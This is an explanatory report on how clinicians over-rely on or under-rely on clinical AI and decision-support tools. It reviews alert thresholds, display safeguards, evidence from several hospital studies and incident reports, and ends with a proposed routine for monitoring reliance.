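The hypothetical emergency department runs a clot detector on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a clot. This table compares three invented settings for the detector, and the middle row is the one used before.

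| Threshold | Clots flagged | Clots missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| Medium | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches three more clots, with 13 extra false flags for each. A further reduction to low catches one more clot and adds 98 false flags. That may still seem worthwhile to catch a treatable stroke, but only if staff respond to flags as they did before. If so many false flags led them to dismiss one real flag in ten, they would miss about two clots, and the low threshold would do more harm than good.

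The right alert threshold depends on what happens to scans the software doesn't flag. If a radiologist reads every scan promptly and thoroughly, they will find some of the clots the software misses, so the hospital can set a higher threshold and have fewer interruptions. If unflagged scans wait until morning, a patient whose clot was missed may lose the chance of treatment, so a lower threshold makes more sense. But Taib and colleagues' experiment suggests that the hospital shouldn't assume radiologists will read unflagged scans as well as they would without the software.

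Hospitals can also withhold advice that is likely to do harm. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study became less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a division of labour proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that study. The AI would read the cases in which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. This would remove many unhelpful prompts, but it depends on both the AI and the clinicians being less confident when they are likely to be wrong. A radiologist who was confident but mistaken would not see the AI's advice, and nobody would check the AI's confident mistakes.

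Smaller display choices can matter too. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI more when it told them what to do than when it presented the same kind of information neutrally. Neutral wording might therefore reduce over-reliance, but it might also reduce the benefit of correct advice. In another study, clinicians made better diagnoses overall when they were shown how certain the AI was, but they did worse when it appeared highly certain. In the experiment by Bernstein's team, a box around a finding seemed to reduce missed cancers, though practice could explain that result.

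The table below rates the evidence that each safeguard reduces the failure it addresses. A hospital that uses a language model for diagnosis has the best reason to try a warning cue, while one that uses an image detector should probably start with the threshold.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or box | Commission errors, when the tool's reasoning is visibly flawed | Weak: several good experiments found little or no protection from wrong advice | Can make wrong advice more convincing |
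| Evidence for and against, or similar past cases | Commission errors | Weak: one positive study of each, with 10 and 16 clinicians | More reading |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Commission errors with written advice | Moderate: one randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors | False reassurance if the rating models share an error |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Commission errors from adopting the tool's answer too early | Weak: experiments with wrong advice disagree | Extra time, and some loss of benefit from a very accurate tool |
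| Training | Commission and omission errors from not knowing how the tool fails | Weak: the trials of trained physicians had no untrained group | Staff time |
| Lower threshold | Omission errors | Certain to reduce the tool's misses if accuracy is otherwise unchanged, but weak for the effect on staff | More false flags |
| Higher threshold | Under-reliance caused by false flags | Weak: it reduces false flags, but the effect on staff is largely untested | More misses by the tool |
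| Advice shown only when the clinician is unsure | Commission errors and distraction from unhelpful advice | Very weak: a proposal based on one experiment | No help for a clinician who is confidently wrong |

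## Finding over-reliance and under-reliance in hospital records

A hospital that uses a tool on current patients usually doesn't know which advice is wrong, so it has to look for over-reliance and under-reliance in the records that staff and software create as they work.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the clinician's decision matched the advice | Whether the advice influenced the decision, and whether either was right |
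| Overrides | Which alerts clinicians dismissed, and sometimes their reasons | Whether they were right to dismiss them |
| Time | How long a clinician had the case or the advice open | What the clinician examined or considered |
| Later outcomes | Whether a patient turned out to have the disease | Mistakes in patients who had no further tests |
| Incident reports | How a particular mistake happened | How common such mistakes are |

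Agreement is the easiest of these to count and the easiest to misread.

### Agreement with advice that nobody saw

The Italian CODES trial measured how often doctors act in line with advice they never see. The trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* (Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned 6,480 patients on the internal medicine wards of Vimercate Hospital to two groups. Software checked every patient's record against 262 rules and generated reminders, for example to reduce a drug's dose because of poor kidney function. Doctors saw the reminders for one group, while the software logged those for the other group without displaying them.

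Doctors resolved 38.0% of the displayed reminders (5,475 of 14,403), meaning they changed the patient's care in a way that dealt with the problem. They also resolved 33.7% of the hidden ones (4,708 of 13,991). Nearly nine in ten of the changes made when reminders were displayed would therefore probably have happened anyway, and a hospital that tracked only displayed reminders could overestimate how often its doctors followed the advice. The true effect of the reminders may be somewhat larger than the 4.3-point difference, because the same doctors treated both groups and could have applied what they learned from displayed reminders to patients whose reminders were hidden.

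A rise in the share of reminders that doctors resolve can also be mistaken for growing trust in the software. That share rose from 25.3% in the first part of the trial to 38.9% in the rest, but the difference between displayed and hidden reminders did not change detectably over time (p = 0.47). The rate therefore seems to have risen about as much for reminders that nobody saw.

### Five years with a lung clot detector

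Most hospitals have no hidden group to compare against. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed the ordinary records of a large US health system, covering 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at eight sites between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks arteries in the lungs.

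The sites introduced a clot detector at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When it found a likely clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and displayed an orange alert with a heatmap. Otherwise the scan kept its place in the queue and received a grey marker.

On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the detector's all-clears and 84% of its flags. These averages give every radiologist equal weight, regardless of how many scans each read. The next table gives every scan equal weight instead. It covers the 53,880 scans for which the researchers had the detector's result, scaled to a total of 1,000.

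| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| Detector gave an all-clear | 16 | 878 |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept all-clears more readily than flags, but the numbers could have another explanation. If the radiologists had ignored the detector and always been right, the table would describe only the detector's accuracy: a sensitivity of 85% (89 of 105), a specificity of 98% (878 of 895) and a positive predictive value of 84% (89 of 106). Radiologists would still agree with more all-clears than flags, because about nine in ten patients had no clot.

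Radiologists who often copied the detector, including its mistakes, could have produced the same table. Overall, radiologists agreed with the detector on 97% of scans, but a radiologist who reported every scan as clear would have agreed with it on 89%.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the detector's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly the same. They continued to report clots in 2% to 3% of the scans that the detector had cleared.

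Radiologists may have learned that many of the flags they doubted were right, and adjusted their trust to match. They may instead have gradually stopped checking flags carefully, which would be automation bias. Either explanation could produce the same rejection rates, as this invented example with 100 flags a year shows.

| | Learning | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right, each year | 85 | 70 |
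| Year 1: flags rejected | 30 (15 right, 15 wrong) | 30 (all wrong) |
| Year 2: flags rejected | 12 (all wrong) | 12 (all wrong) |
| Real clots dismissed, year 1 to year 2 | 15 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| False flags accepted, year 1 to year 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 18 |

In the left column, the radiologists stop dismissing real clots, while in the right column they start diagnosing clots in 18 healthy people a year. That diagnosis usually leads to blood-thinning drugs, which can cause bleeding.

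Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues present both explanations without choosing between them. They add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability. The company also improved the detector's interface during the study, which could have made correct flags easier to confirm.

Part of the fall in rejection rates may not reflect a change in radiologists' behaviour. If they had accepted 18 more flags in every 100 and nothing else had changed, the share of scans reported as showing a clot would have risen by about two percentage points, but the study found no discernible change in that share. The yearly rejection rates also appear to be simple averages across sites, so a small site with an unusual first year could have exaggerated the fall.

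The health system could distinguish learning from automation bias by having a panel re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the flag or the original report. The panel should find that radiologists dismissed fewer real clots in the second year if they were learning, and that they accepted more false flags if automation bias was growing.

Existing records could narrow down the possible causes with less effort. Radiologists who joined in the third year had no experience with the detector. If they rejected 30% of flags at first and fewer later, personal experience would be a likely cause. If they rejected only 12% from the start, a change in the detector, the interface or the department's habits would be more likely.

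The scans that the detector cleared offer a partial check for omission errors. If radiologists had stopped searching these scans, they would have found fewer clots in them, but the average rate at which they found clots stayed at 2% to 3%. This is mildly reassuring, although the rate for the typical radiologist fell.

### Differences between radiologists

A hospital might want to use such records to identify individuals who rely on a tool too much or too little. Radiologists in this study varied widely in how often they rejected the tool's flags. The 95th percentile rejection rate was about 65% at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. The median rate fell from around 20% to zero.

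Chance explains some of this variation. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which means about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about three in ten would reject none of their seven, and one in 11 would reject three or more. A manager could easily mistake the first group for uncritical and the second for stubborn.

Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0% (p = 0.037). The researchers compared several characteristics, so one difference of this size could be due to chance, and the data don't show which group was right more often. Neither years of experience nor time of day was clearly related to rejection.

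The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered a flag. The relationship with agreement was not a straight line:

| Group of radiologists | Flags hovered over | Flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Least engaged quarter | 8% | 81% |
| Second quarter | 18% | 88% |
| Third quarter | 26% | 91% |
| Most engaged quarter | 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the alerts and trusted their own reading, while the most engaged examined the evidence and found reasons to reject the alerts. If so, the two groups had the same agreement rate but used the detector in opposite ways. Hovering over an alert is a crude measure of attention, though, because a radiologist can study the whole scan without doing it.

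### What later scans and deaths can show

Later scans might show whether the radiologist or the detector was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had a detector result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days.

| First scan | Second scan: both found no clot | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found a clot | Only the detector found a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
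| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% | 0% |
| Only the detector found a clot | 65% | 31% | 4% | 0% |

More than half of the clots that only the radiologists had reported were gone on the second scan, but this does not prove that their overrides were mistakes. Doctors usually treat a reported clot, and it may dissolve within a month.

The groups were also small. The published percentages imply about 48 patients in the first row and 26 in the second. In about eight of those 26, the radiologist had dismissed an earlier flag, and the radiologist and the detector then both recognised a clot. The radiologist may have missed the clot the first time, or it may have formed afterwards. Rereading the original scans could settle which happened, so these are the most informative cases in the study for a hospital worried about under-reliance.

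Only about one patient in 20 with a rejected flag had a second scan within 30 days. Those who did were probably sicker or still had symptoms, so they can't represent the rest.

Broader outcomes are even harder to interpret. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the detector to 5.1% afterwards. This difference is too large to be chance, although the paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the proportion of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, either of which could explain the increase in deaths. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed near 3.6 hours, but that includes waiting for the scan, so it can't show whether radiologists looked less carefully.

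### Overridden alerts and ignored advice

Under-reliance seems easier to find because many systems log each alert that a clinician dismisses. In their review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate does not by itself show under-reliance. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians overrode about 73% of alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. At those rates, out of every 100 alerts, clinicians rightly dismissed about 44, wrongly dismissed 29 and followed 27. If all the alerts they followed were correct, they dismissed 29 of the 56 alerts they should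 have followed, a serious under-reliance rate of 52%.

The CODES trial has no equivalent figure. Doctors left 62% of the displayed reminders unresolved, but the hospital had no formal process for identifying inappropriate reminders and accepted the supplier's rules without checking them. Moja and colleagues suspect that many reminders were clinically unimportant. Displaying the reminders made no detectable difference to deaths or length of stay, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths.

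*Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests* (Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial of advice about which scans to order, covering 26 departments in three university hospitals. Software called the ESR iGuide scored each request as appropriate, appropriate under certain conditions or inappropriate. In 13 randomly chosen departments, the software showed doctors the score and suggested alternatives, and the doctors could change the request.

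| Departments | Inappropriate requests before | Inappropriate requests after |
|---|---|---|
| With advice | 7.6% (1,007 of 13,338) | 6.4% (461 of 7,206) |
| Without advice | 6.3% (1,367 of 21,625) | 5.2% (518 of 10,055) |

The share of inappropriate requests fell by about the same amount in both groups, and the software had no significant effect in the main analysis (p = 0.69). Without the comparison group, the hospitals might have credited the software with the improvement. Few doctors changed a request that the software had flagged as inappropriate, and a few switched to a less appropriate test, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*. Every department stopped using the software when the trial ended.

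This looks like under-reliance, but the software itself classified the requests as appropriate or inappropriate, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have misclassified some because it lacked information about the patient. They had also expected about 20% of requests to be inappropriate but found 7%, which left little to correct. According to a press release on idw, a German-language science news service, the software might be more useful in smaller hospitals and doctors' practices.

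The timing of the advice probably didn't help. In *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*, Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues (2025) explain that doctors had to choose a scan before entering the reason for it, so the advice came after they had made up their minds. They also found the menus cumbersome. A fourth hospital let doctors type the reason in their own words, and the software could score only 15.8% of 42,855 sessions there. The researchers excluded that hospital from the trial. Another study of the same software, *Advancing acceptance*, also found that physicians had little trust in it and seldom used it.

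The German team struggled to link the advice to what doctors did next. At first, the iGuide and the radiology department's system had no shared identification number for each request, and they logged different times for the same request. The iGuide's records did not show which department made each request, and some hospitals objected on data protection grounds to tracking individual doctors. The team had expected to set up the software in two months, but it took 26. A hospital that wants to monitor reliance should therefore check before launch that it can connect each piece of advice to the decision that followed.

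### When clinicians stop opening the tool

Clinicians can also ignore a tool without overriding anything. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system built on several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

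Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within shifts, each additional hour of work reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but later hours may also be busier or bring different patients, and the reported figures can't separate these causes. The odds of doctors using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Doctors may have been choosing the cases where they expected it to help most, so lower use in other cases is not necessarily under-reliance.

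Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.077). *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports a much larger gain at Rambam hospital in Haifa, where the developers of what appears to be the same system said it had cut waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes.

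A hospital that measures agreement only when doctors open the advice could miss a decline in how often they open it. If doctors consistently agreed with 90% of the advice they read, the agreement rate would stay at 90% while the share of patients whose doctor had read and agreed with it fell from 61% to 27%.

### What incident reports reveal

Unlike rates, an incident report can show how one person's reliance on software led to another's. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reconstructed a well-known example in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). In 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the university's hospital received 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one.

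1. The patient normally took one tablet of Septra, containing 160 mg of the drug used to calculate the dose. Because he weighed less than 40 kg, hospital policy required the doctor to order it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.
2. The calculated dose did not match the size of a tablet, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead.
3. The doctor typed "160", but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight and ordered more than 6,000 mg.
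4. The software displayed an overdose alert. The doctor dismissed it, and so did the pharmacist. Both were used to seeing large numbers of alerts that didn't matter.
5. A robot in the pharmacy packed the 38½ tablets.
6. The nurse thought the number was strange. She scanned the barcodes, and the system confirmed that the tablets matched the order, so she gave them to the patient.

The patient had a seizure and briefly stopped breathing, but survived.

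The doctor and the pharmacist rejected correct advice, which is under-reliance. The nurse over-relied on the barcode system, which could check only whether the tablets matched the order, not whether the order was safe. The frequent false alerts and the seemingly dependable barcode check both made the overdose more likely to reach the patient.

The routine records would have looked normal. The two dismissed overdose alerts would be two entries among thousands in a log of overrides, and the barcode scan would count as a successful check. Investigators understood what had happened only because the patient was obviously harmed and they asked the staff to explain their thinking.

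Few reports to regulators contain this much detail. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about devices that used machine learning. Most (93%) involved a problem with the device, commonly with its input data, such as a poor image. Only 7% involved a problem with how people used the device, but those reports were about four times as likely to describe harm.

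That 7% amounts to about 19 reports in nearly seven years, and automation bias would account for only some of them. This count is almost certainly far too low. Missed cases are hard to notice, and a cancer found later looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis unless someone checks what the software showed on the day of the scan. The software may also have worked as designed, with an error rate its maker had disclosed, in which case there is no malfunction to report. Clinicians who followed bad advice may also be afraid of blame if they report it.

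The reports also have no denominator, because nobody records how often clinicians used each device without incident. A rise in reports could therefore mean more harm, more use or greater willingness to report. Software that falls outside the legal definition of a device, including much of the decision support that checks prescriptions, may not appear in these reports.

### Do clinicians lose skill when AI helps them?

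Relying on a tool could also make clinicians worse at working without it. The evidence that has attracted the most attention comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

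*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

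The study compared centres before and after they introduced AI and included no centres without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so doctors may have had less time for each one and found fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways that statistical adjustment did not capture.

Even if the software caused the fall, the reason may be a change in habit rather than "deskilling". Doctors may have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when it was off. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. A change in habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost skill would require retraining. The study did not follow doctors for long enough to tell which happened.

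Later reviews have treated the result as part of a wider pattern. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, interpret the colonoscopy finding as a decline in skill and cite a 2026 scoping review that found that clinicians performed worse when they lost AI support. But such reviews summarise existing results rather than repeat the experiment. A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to receive the software later, and measure unaided detection in both groups before, during and after its use.

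### A monitoring routine

A hospital can use local validation to estimate what share of flags staff should reject. In the stroke centre from the earlier examples, the clot detector flags 135 of 1,000 scans and 45 of those flags are false, so staff who judged every flag correctly would reject 33%. In the emergency department, 49 of 67 flags are false, so they would reject 73%. A single target for both departments would push staff in at least one of them to accept false flags or reject correct ones.

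Some variation around the benchmark is normal. If the stroke centre reads 1,000 scans in a quarter, the number of rejected flags would usually vary between about 34 and 56 by chance alone. If staff rejected only 20, they might be accepting false flags, or the detector might be producing fewer. If they rejected 70, they might be dismissing real clots, or the detector might have become less accurate. A count outside the expected range is a reason to review the scans, because the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

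Staff could reject a normal number of flags but still reject the wrong ones. The hospital therefore needs to review some cases even when nothing has changed, including cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed, because a review limited to disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

The following routine is a reasonable starting point for a clot detector. No study has tested its intervals and triggers, and a hospital with few patients would need longer intervals.

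| What to count | How often | What should prompt a case review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible patients whose clinician opened the advice, by hour of shift | Monthly | A sustained fall, or much lower use at certain hours |
| Number of flags, and the share that further tests confirm | Monthly | A result outside the range expected from local validation |
| Share of flags that staff reject | Quarterly | A change in either direction that is larger than chance would explain |
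| Patients diagnosed with a clot after a rejected flag or an unflagged scan | Monthly | Every case |
| Random sample of accepted flags and unflagged scans, re-read without the advice or the original report | Quarterly | Any missed clot, or an increase in accepted false flags |
| Staff accuracy on past scans, with the tool switched off | Yearly | A clear fall since the previous test |
| Incident reports and near misses | As they arrive | Any harm, or several reports of the same mistake |

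The hospital should repeat the relevant checks after any change to the software, scanner or threshold. It should also record the date of the change so that the tool's owner does not mistake the effect of an update for a change in staff behaviour.

Re-reading a random sample of scans is a weak way to find rare mistakes. If a second radiologist checks 100 unflagged scans and finds no missed clot, the rate of missed clots could still be as high as about 3%. In the emergency department example, the detector misses two clots among 933 unflagged scans, so a sample of 100 would probably contain neither. Searching the records for patients later diagnosed with a clot is more likely to find the missed clots.

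The yearly test without the tool follows a proposal by Vaishya and Vaish, who recommend periodic "AI-off" assessments for surgical trainees. A hospital can extend the test to experienced staff and add a second part, in which staff read the same scans with the tool's advice, some of it wrong. The first part would show whether unaided skill is declining, and the second would measure over-reliance directly. The scans need to change from year to year, or staff may remember the answers.

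For advice that is not urgent, a hospital could also copy the CODES trial and hide the advice for a small random share of patients. Comparing decisions with and without the advice would show how much of the agreement the tool causes. Hiding a stroke alert would be hard to justify because a delay could make a patient miss the chance of treatment.

A case reviewer should first judge the scan without seeing the tool's advice, then check what the tool displayed, when the clinician opened it and what the clinician did next. If the advice was wrong and the clinician followed it, the reviewer should ask whether the clinician had already reached the same conclusion. Few hospitals record what clinicians concluded before seeing the advice, so the reviewer will often have to ask the clinician within days, before they forget.
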